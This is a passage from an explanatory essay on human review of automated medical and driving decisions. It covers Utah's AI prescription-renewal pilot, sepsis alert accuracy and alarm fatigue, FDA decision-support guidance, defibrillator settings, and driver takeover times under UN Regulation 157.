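Early news reports described a stricter first stage than the signed agreement requires. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the agreement requires review for 250 patients in total. The agreement lists nine drug classes, so the reported rule would have meant 2,250 reviewed renewals, including 250 for blood thinners.

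Doctronic has to measure how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without technical trouble, but the agreement doesn't set the results required to move from one stage to the next. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two state bodies promise that the second stage will not begin until the first has shown "consistent safety", but they don't define the phrase. The office can modify or cancel the pilot, while the state's Medical Licensing Board has only an advisory role.

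Utah had some excuse for leaving the passing mark open, because nobody knew in advance how often two doctors would agree about a renewal. But a state that chooses the mark after seeing the results, while a company is waiting to expand, will find it hard to choose one that the company's results don't meet.

### What 250 renewals can prove

If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors, that would be reassuring, but it wouldn't rule out an error rate of 1%. An AI with that error rate would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 250 right. At an error rate of 1.2%, the chance falls to about 5%, the cutoff statisticians usually use.

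If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* renewals without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest error rate compatible with an error-free record at 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the **rule of three**.

| Renewals reviewed, no errors found | Highest compatible error rate | Errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
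| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

For simplicity, the table treats each patient as one renewal, so the second row shows the case where doctors find no errors in either of the first two stages. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, doctors would have to review about 30,000 renewals without finding an error.

Even these limits hold only if the reviewer notices every error. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, like the CT reviewer in the earlier example, the error rate could still be 2%, or 2,000 errors per 100,000 renewals, after 250 reviews with no errors found. Reviewers also rely on the information the AI has collected. If a patient forgets to mention black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, the AI and the doctor may both approve the renewal.

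The result for all drugs together is also weak evidence about the most dangerous ones. Five of the 192 drugs belong to the class that prevents blood clots. If patients asked for every drug equally often, 250 renewals would include only six or seven from that class. Seven renewals without an error would be compatible with an error rate as high as 35%. This is the main reason it matters whether Utah counts 250 patients overall or 250 renewals per class.

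### What the doctors found

Doctronic's accuracy claims began with a paper by its own staff on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Nobody outside the company had reviewed the paper, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The paper also evaluated urgent care rather than prescription renewals, and diagnosing a sore throat is not much like deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

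Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports newer, more relevant figures from the pilot's first five months, again based on reviews by the company's doctors. Per 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows.

| AI's decision | Requests | Doctors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | First doctor agreed with 655; a second doctor cleared 43 more; 22 remained in doubt |
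| Send to a doctor | 280 | Doctors agreed with 193 and thought 87 overly cautious |

Both doctors withheld approval from about 3% of the renewals that the AI recommended. They had asked for more information, and the answers might have been harmless, so the 3% is not a count of injured patients. At about three months, the state reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk".

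The 3% may also be too low. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. It could not catch renewals that the first doctor had wrongly approved. A fairer design would send the second doctor a random mix of approved and questioned renewals, without revealing which were which.

The same figures give a rough idea of what the doctor's check is worth. For every 1,000 requests, the check held up 65 renewals, of which the second doctor considered 43 appropriate. Leaving aside the doctors' time, the check is worthwhile on that evidence if letting through one doubtful renewal is more than about twice as bad as delaying one good one. That seems very likely for a blood thinner, but not for vitamin E.

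There is less independent evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside team tried to trick the system and found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but the office also had no robust evidence of benefit. It later began an independent review of the pilot's data. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, so its safety record covers only the AI working with a doctor's check.

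Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now passes on. That would spare patients some unnecessary calls, but the doctors' earlier reviews do not show how well the changed system would handle the extra cases. A sensible rule would restart the count for the affected drugs after any such change.

### Safeguards for rare and serious errors

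Suppose 1 renewal in 10,000 leads to a fatal bleed. The first 250 renewals would have only about a 2.5% chance of including one. Over 100,000 renewals, about ten patients would die. A review of a 10% sample would include about one of those ten renewals, but only after the patient had taken the pills.

The alternative to sampling is to decide beforehand which drugs and answers always need a doctor, as Tan and colleagues recommend for factors that rarely matter but are very important when they do. Utah's office moved towards this approach in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticised the inclusion of particular drugs on the list.

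The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs the chatbot could renew. For three drugs that reduce clotting, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days. A doctor would see the patient at around day 90 and twice a year after that, and every renewal would require current laboratory results. The chatbot also could not renew short courses of steroids.

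Under these rules, a doctor still decides whether a patient should be on a blood thinner, and the AI handles only renewals between visits. That is a much smaller role than a stage-three AI would have under the original agreement, and easier to defend. The state later told the medical board that one drug was no longer on the list.

The office was less convincing on medical records. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but not a patient's kidney function, blood pressure or recent hospital stay. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a free telehealth visit first. It decided instead that the company need only recommend these steps and write down why a patient declines. One of its reasons was that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin and statins, and the same memorandum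 describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

### Who benefits from an easier renewal

The stronger argument for the pilot is that many patients don't have a careful doctor waiting to renew their prescription. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites research linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals wouldn't prevent all of those deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost or for other reasons. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription.

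Doctors often rush ordinary renewals too. The office describes clinicians covering for colleagues and working through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests, though it admits that national data on this are limited. Japan's criterion of reliability may therefore mean comparing the AI with a tired, hurried doctor.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagrees that renewals are routine. In April, 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision and that patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it began. The state declined the next day because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about the later stages.

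National associations have sided with the board. The American Medical Association warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". The American College of Physicians opposes approval by AI without a doctor's review at the time, and argues that an AI's agreement with doctors doesn't by itself prove that it is safe. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) made the more practical objection that the chatbot can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

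Both sides have money at stake. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Medical Economics (2026), and hopes to add more drugs. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Such fears are a reason to want reviewers who work for neither the company nor the doctors' associations, though they don't make the doctors' arguments wrong.

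The pilot starts well on Japan's other criteria, since the patient already knows the drug and a clinician once judged it suitable. Urgency is a weak reason to drop the doctor, though, because a renewal can usually wait a few hours. A Utah pharmacist may also already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or the last quantity supplied. The shortage of doctors is a better reason, but it applies mainly to patients who don't have one. For someone with a regular doctor, an AI renewal may replace the appointment at which that doctor would have noticed a problem. Utah could require the medical record for patients with a regular doctor, who are also the most likely to have a record, and leave the easier route open to the rest.

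### Liability and the spread of AI prescribing

Doctronic's terms of service originally stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Utah's office asked Doctronic to remove that clause and said a damages cap of $200 or six months' fees should not apply to renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said courts had not yet worked out whether the company would bear the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally has.

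Federal regulators have mostly not intervened. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts believe Doctronic falls under its authority. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

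Utah has approved more pilots. In March, it signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose chatbot may renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs but not change a dose (TechRepublic, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*). In October, it announced three others (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health will prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne. Clinicians supervise all three in phases. The AI could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

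The acne pilot goes further than renewals because it lets AI start a treatment that no clinician has chosen for the patient. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, defends the pilot as comparatively low risk. That is reasonable for a mild cream but less so for an acne drug with serious side effects, so the list of permitted drugs again matters more than the condition. Utah has at least answered one criticism of the Doctronic pilot by bringing in third-party evaluators.

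Texas and Wyoming also waive some rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have gone further and proposed licences for AI that diagnoses or prescribes without human supervision. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that the bills, Idaho's House Bill 945 and Iowa's HSB 766, would require audits. Utah's waiver expires unless the state extends it, which gives Doctronic a reason to keep producing evidence. Legislators who create a lasting licence now would do so before Utah has published any results from renewals that no doctor checked first.

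## Sepsis alerts and defibrillators: how much time a clinician has

A prescription renewal can usually wait a few hours for a doctor, but a heart that has stopped pumping cannot. Whether a person can usefully check a machine therefore depends on the time budget, which runs from the moment the person learns that they must act to the moment when acting no longer helps. These are rough budgets for four medical judgements:

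| Judgement | Time budget | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Hours or days | Read the record and approve the renewal |
| Responding to a sepsis alert | Under an hour to several hours | Examine the patient, order tests, start treatment |
| Giving a shock with a public defibrillator | A minute or two | Keep people clear and press the button |
| Giving a shock with an implanted defibrillator | Seconds | Nothing, so a clinician chooses the settings beforehand |

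Drivers and pilots may also have only seconds. Sepsis is the hardest of the four to plan for, because the clinician has time to check the alert but not to wait long.

### What a clinician does after an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in deaths. So clinicians have no sharp deadline, because late treatment still helps, though less than early treatment.

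One of the most widely used sepsis alerts comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. Every 15 minutes, its software gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor then has to examine the patient, order tests such as a blood culture, and decide whether to start antibiotics and fluids, because the score doesn't identify an infection or choose a drug.

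A rough calculation suggests that examining the patients the software flags before giving them antibiotics is worth the delay. In the four health systems described below, about 10% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. If an hour's delay raises that rate by 4%, to 10.4%, a ten-minute examination would cause about one extra death per 1,500 patients with sepsis. At the site with the most false alarms, the software would flag about 10,000 patients without sepsis for every 1,500 with it. Some of those 10,000 would need antibiotics anyway, but antibiotics can cause severe allergic reactions and gut infections, so treating them all would probably do more harm than the ten-minute delay.

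If nobody is free to examine the patient for three hours, however, the same assumptions give one extra death per 83 patients with sepsis. The 4% figure is an association and may overstate the effect of delay, but at any steady rate, a three-hour wait would cause 18 times as many extra deaths as the time taken by the examination.

### How many alerts for each case of sepsis

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test covering 38,455 hospitalisations. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis in that test, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

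Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor was already treating them. An alert that mostly follows the doctor's suspicion gives the doctor no extra time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's apparent success rate fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

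A second version followed in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. When they set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new one flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

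The share of patients who have sepsis (*π*), the alert's sensitivity (*s*) and its specificity (*t*) determine how many patients a clinician has to check for each true case.

Alerts per true case = 1 + (1 − *π*)(1 − *t*) / (*π·s*)

At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, sensitivity was 60% and specificity was 83%. The formula gives 1 + (0.959 × 0.17) / (0.041 × 0.60), or about 7.6. The table shows the results for all four sites, counting one alert per hospital visit.

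| Site | Sepsis cases per 1,000 visits | Cases flagged | False alarms | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 163 | 7.6 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 112 | 3.9 |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 58 | 3.8 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 39 | 4.6 |

Sepsis was least common at MetroHealth, and a lower rate of sepsis tends to mean more false alarms per case. But the software's specificity there was 96%, so staff would still have fewer alerts to check per case than staff in Michigan. Sites also need different thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, the software would have to alert staff at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few.

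Suppose a nurse answers the alerts for 60 new patients per shift and needs five minutes per alert. (Both figures are invented.) At Michigan's rates, the nurse would get about 11 alerts and spend 56 minutes on them, or 38 minutes per true case. At MetroHealth's rates, the nurse would get three alerts and spend 15 minutes on them.

That is manageable, but the software rescores every patient four times an hour and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues found that if every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. At five minutes each, 35 alerts would take almost three hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for a patient, say for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones are still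 false. Silencing alerts could also hide a patient's decline after a nurse has dismissed the first one.

The table makes the model look better than it is. The software isn't reliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the alert would catch only about 42% of the total. The alert can also raise its measured accuracy by prompting doctors to order a culture and give antibiotics, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had done both. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

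The model gives clinicians some extra time. For the cases it caught, the median alert came 1.4 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis at Emory and 7.1 hours before that sign in Michigan. But a quarter of those alerts at Emory came 36 minutes or less before it, so a nurse who was busy with another patient could lose all the extra time.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms start to ignore true ones too, a problem called alarm fatigue. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, though *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this to workload as well as to the model's faults. The emergency physician Karin Molander told Scientific American that some sepsis programs raise so many false alarms that clinicians turn the alert off without acknowledging it.

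Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive alert less useful. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A sensitive setting produces 400 alerts, 32 of them for patients with sepsis, and staff check 40% of the alerts. A stricter setting produces 120 alerts, 24 of them for patients with sepsis, and staff check 80%. If staff are equally likely to check true and false alerts, they reach about 13 patients with sepsis under the sensitive setting and 19 under the stricter one.

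Experienced nurses may be good at guessing which alerts are true, which would narrow the gap. A hospital can find out only by recording which alerts its staff answer. A model's published sensitivity doesn't show this, because a case counts as caught even if nobody looked at the alert.

Wong and colleagues suggest having a bedside nurse, or staff at a team meeting, sort true alerts from false ones. They also suggest using the alert for less urgent steps, such as adding a patient to a watchlist. Over a whole hospital stay, staff would handle only four to eight alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis. A watchlist suits an alert that is usually wrong because nobody has to interrupt their work, but it loses some of the time the alert was meant to save.

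### Whether alerts save lives

The best-known evidence in favour comes from TREWS, an alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of its use in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of death 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

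That doesn't prove the alert saved anyone, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response. As Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out, a team may confirm an alert late because it is small or overwhelmed, which would be bad for patients with or without an alert. Confusing symptoms may also delay confirmation and make patients harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could, but some may not have been recorded.

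Every patient in the comparison also had an alert, so the study compares fast and slow responses rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. Some of the doctors who confirmed an alert within minutes may already have suspected sepsis and would have treated the patient just as quickly without the alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is a stronger claim than the study's design can support.

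Randomised trials are a better guide, but most have measured how quickly patients were treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai trial, an AI alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell by only four minutes because the hospital was already quick.

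The largest trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, did measure deaths. It covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. At first, the software recorded its alerts without showing them to anyone. The researchers then switched the alerts on for five more wards every two months, in random order. According to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, the analysis included 60,055 patients, and those on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Within 12 hours of an alert, they were also 30% more likely to be tested for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and about twice as likely to be prescribed intravenous fluids.

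This is good evidence that an alert can save lives by prompting clinicians to act, but the alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, not AI. The design is also weaker because the months with visible alerts came after the months without them. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the alerts from changes in care during the pandemic. Critical Care Reviews adds that hospitals should weigh the benefit against false positives and complications from antibiotics.

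In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, a study of four trusts, deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four after the trusts introduced digital alerts. After adjusting for existing trends and differences between patients, the researchers could link a significant fall to the alert in only one. A hospital that just compared deaths before and after installing an alert could therefore easily credit the alert with a fall it didn't cause. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, so their results don't show whether Epic's new version saves lives.

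### The FDA's test: time to review the advice

American law treats some software that advises clinicians as a medical device and exempts the rest. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the heart's electrical activity.
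2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition tests whether human intervention can work. If a doctor can see which facts and guidelines led to a recommendation, the FDA relies on the doctor to catch a bad one. Otherwise, the FDA regulates the software as a device, and the maker may need clearance or approval before selling it.

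The Act doesn't mention urgent decisions, but the FDA has treated them as a special case since 2022. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that the agency's guidance that year interpreted the third condition as excluding software for time-critical decisions. In the guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA argued that urgency increases automation bias because the user has no time to consider other information. It also cited the lack of time as a reason for failing the fourth condition, so urgent software failed two of the four.

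On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance to consider time only under the fourth condition, and on 29 January it deleted leftover references to time under the third. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees some helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation. The FDA's list of devices still includes software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, because such software gives a specific diagnosis or directive and supports an urgent decision.

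Two examples in the new guidance show that the FDA's treatment of a program can depend on how soon the predicted event would happen. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same program as a device if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

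BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson objected in 2022 that the FDA had added the time-critical test to what Congress wrote. The 2026 version of the guidance addresses this objection better than the earlier one did, because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but a doctor can't independently review it without enough time.

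The FDA's reasoning is stronger than its evidence. It cites only one paper, from a 2004 aerospace conference, for the claim that urgency increases automation bias. It also gives no figure for how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical. Its examples include software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need to go into hospital, although a doctor might have days to respond. A better test would compare the time a professional needs to review the advice with the time they have, both of which the software's maker could measure.

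Regulating the software as a device moves part of the check earlier, when the FDA can ask for evidence about the software as a whole, but it doesn't give the clinician more time. Hospitals still need to test the software themselves, because the accuracy of Epic's model differed so much between health systems.

### Defibrillators: a shock without a second opinion

A defibrillator gives the heart an electric shock to stop a dangerous rhythm. Its software analyses the heart's electrical signal, so it fails the FDA's first condition regardless of how much time the clinician has. The software usually follows fixed rules, which makes it simpler than most AI, but it raises the same question of when to involve a person.

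A bystander using a public defibrillator sticks two pads to the patient's chest. The machine analyses the heart rhythm and prepares a shock only if the rhythm needs one. On most models, the bystander then presses a button to deliver it, after checking that nobody is touching the patient, which the machine can't detect. The bystander doesn't review the diagnosis, because few bystanders could read a heart rhythm and there would be no time to ask someone who can. This division of judgement makes good use of an untrained person, who can prevent an injury but can't order a shock for a patient whose rhythm doesn't need one.

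An implanted defibrillator acts without anyone's approval. It monitors the heartbeat continuously, and if the rate stays above a set limit for a set time, it tries to restore a normal rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing or a shock. The patient may already be unconscious by then. But the device can mistake a fast, less dangerous rhythm for a deadly one and give a needless shock, which is painful and frightening.

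The MADIT-RIT trial, which Moss and colleagues reported in 2012, tested whether settings that trigger treatment less readily would reduce such mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned one of three settings to each of 1,500 patients who had a high risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one. The table shows how long each setting waited before treating a fast heartbeat.

| Setting | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
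|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the risk of a first inappropriate treatment was 79% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, and 76% lower with the delayed setting. The risk of death was also lower, by 55% with the high-rate setting (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%) and by 44% with the delayed setting, though the 44% reduction was not quite statistically significant.

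The delayed setting shows how waiting can take the place of a reviewer. Some fast rhythms stop by themselves, so a device that waits can detect whether the patient still needs treatment. The wait is shortest at the highest heart rates, when the patient has the least time. The high-rate setting is weaker evidence for waiting, because it also left slower rhythms untreated. The trial doesn't establish why fewer patients died, and its results may not apply to people who have already survived a dangerous rhythm.

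A hospital could try the same idea with sepsis by having the software alert staff only after two high scores in a row, 15 minutes apart. On the earlier assumptions, the wait would cause about one more death per 1,000 patients with sepsis. The wait would be worthwhile if having fewer false alarms let clinicians reach those patients more than 15 minutes sooner after an alert.

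## Automated cars: handing control back to a person

Unlike an implanted defibrillator, which treats the patient without anyone's approval, some automated cars hand control back to a person while the car is moving. That person may have been watching a film. At 130 km/h, the car travels 36 metres during each second the driver is given to take over.

Engineers grade automated driving by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in at once if something goes wrong. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, so the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals.

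The two levels come under different international rules. UN Regulation No. 171 (published on EUR-Lex) sets minimum safety requirements for Level 2 assistance. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which drive the car within its lane on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency describes them as among the first systems on the market that a driver can safely hand control to (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated May 2026).

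### The ten seconds in Regulation No. 157

When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, the handover goes like this:

1. The system issues a "transition demand", a request to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also shuts off any film or game on the car's own screens.
2. After 4 seconds at most, the request must escalate and include a warning that the driver can feel.
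3. Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car that can change lanes by itself looks for a safer place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. Other cars stop in their own lane.
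5. The system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they have restarted the engine.

These distances assume that the car keeps a steady speed until it starts to brake:

| Speed | Distance in 4 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total from request to standstill | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 111 m | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
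| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

When the system can anticipate an event, such as the driver's exit from the motorway, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop the car before that point if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the request must come more than half a kilometre ahead.

Unexpected events are harder. At 130 km/h, the sensors have to detect only what is within 150 metres, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. The car may reach a stretch of road without lane markings while the driver is still putting down a phone. The system therefore has to handle the situation that made it request help for several seconds on its own.

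The system also can't rely on the driver to avoid a collision. If another car brakes hard or a load falls from a truck, the system must brake by itself, at full force if necessary. It is sensible to hand control to the driver only when a situation develops slowly, because a driver given ten seconds to take over would be too late to avoid an obstacle 150 metres away.

As an exception, the system may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. The United Nations text allows for a car in this state no longer meeting the regulation's requirements. It defines severe failures as very unlikely, so a driver's protection in such a case depends on how reliable the parts are.

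### Is the driver available?

A driver who is asleep or in the back seat can't act on a request to take back control. The system must issue a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a conscious movement of the head, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues the request.

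These delays add up. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the system has confirmed both signs. The system could take 30 seconds to notice, spend 15 on the warning and wait 10 more after the request. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost 2 kilometres before it began to stop. That delay may be acceptable as long as the system can drive safely by itself, but it would be far too long for a Level 2 car.

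The availability test is deliberately weak, so a driver who is reading will pass it. A stricter test applies when the driver takes back control. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system must also confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

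The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The system may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, and it may weaken or suppress a driver's input that would itself cause an imminent collision. Limiting the driver's input is reasonable when, for example, someone wakes suddenly and steers towards a truck, because they are in a poor position to judge what to do. But it depends on the system recognising the danger correctly.

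Japan's guidelines include a duty to settle who is responsible in each phase. A recorder helps with this by storing the time of each request and handover, but the times need to be accurate only to within one second. A car at motorway speed travels 36 metres in that time, so the record might not show who was driving when a crash began.

The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the regulation originally applied only up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h, and regulators have since adopted further supplements. The minimum wait is ten seconds at either speed, although a car travelling at 130 km/h covers more than twice the distance in that time.

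### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that calls for action, to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average times from 129 studies. The averages ranged widely. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in one study, where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another, where the request came with a 60-second countdown.

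Drivers took over faster on average when the situation was urgent, when they had taken over before in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

The effect of urgency makes long takeover times hard to interpret. A driver who waits 20 seconds of a 60-second countdown may simply be finishing a paragraph. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. An earlier review, whose figures they report, shows drivers using part of any extra time:

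| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers in the last row had four more seconds than drivers in the first row and used about two of them. The rows come from different studies, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to this result.

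Two other reviews address the UN's ten-second minimum more directly. One concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other that 10 seconds seems adequate. Both were narrative reviews of fewer than 20 studies, so they support the minimum but don't prove it.

Nearly all the drivers were in simulators, so they may have responded faster or slower than they would on a real road. They knew they were in an experiment and would have expected something to happen, whereas a real driver may not have been asked to take over for months. But the participants were in no danger, so some may not have hurried.

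Drivers can take over quickly and still drive badly. In simulator experiments, drivers with less warning reacted sooner but drove less well afterwards. Drivers also performed worse after a period of automated driving than drivers who had been in control throughout. A driver with a hand on the wheel at three seconds may not have noticed the motorcycle in the next lane.

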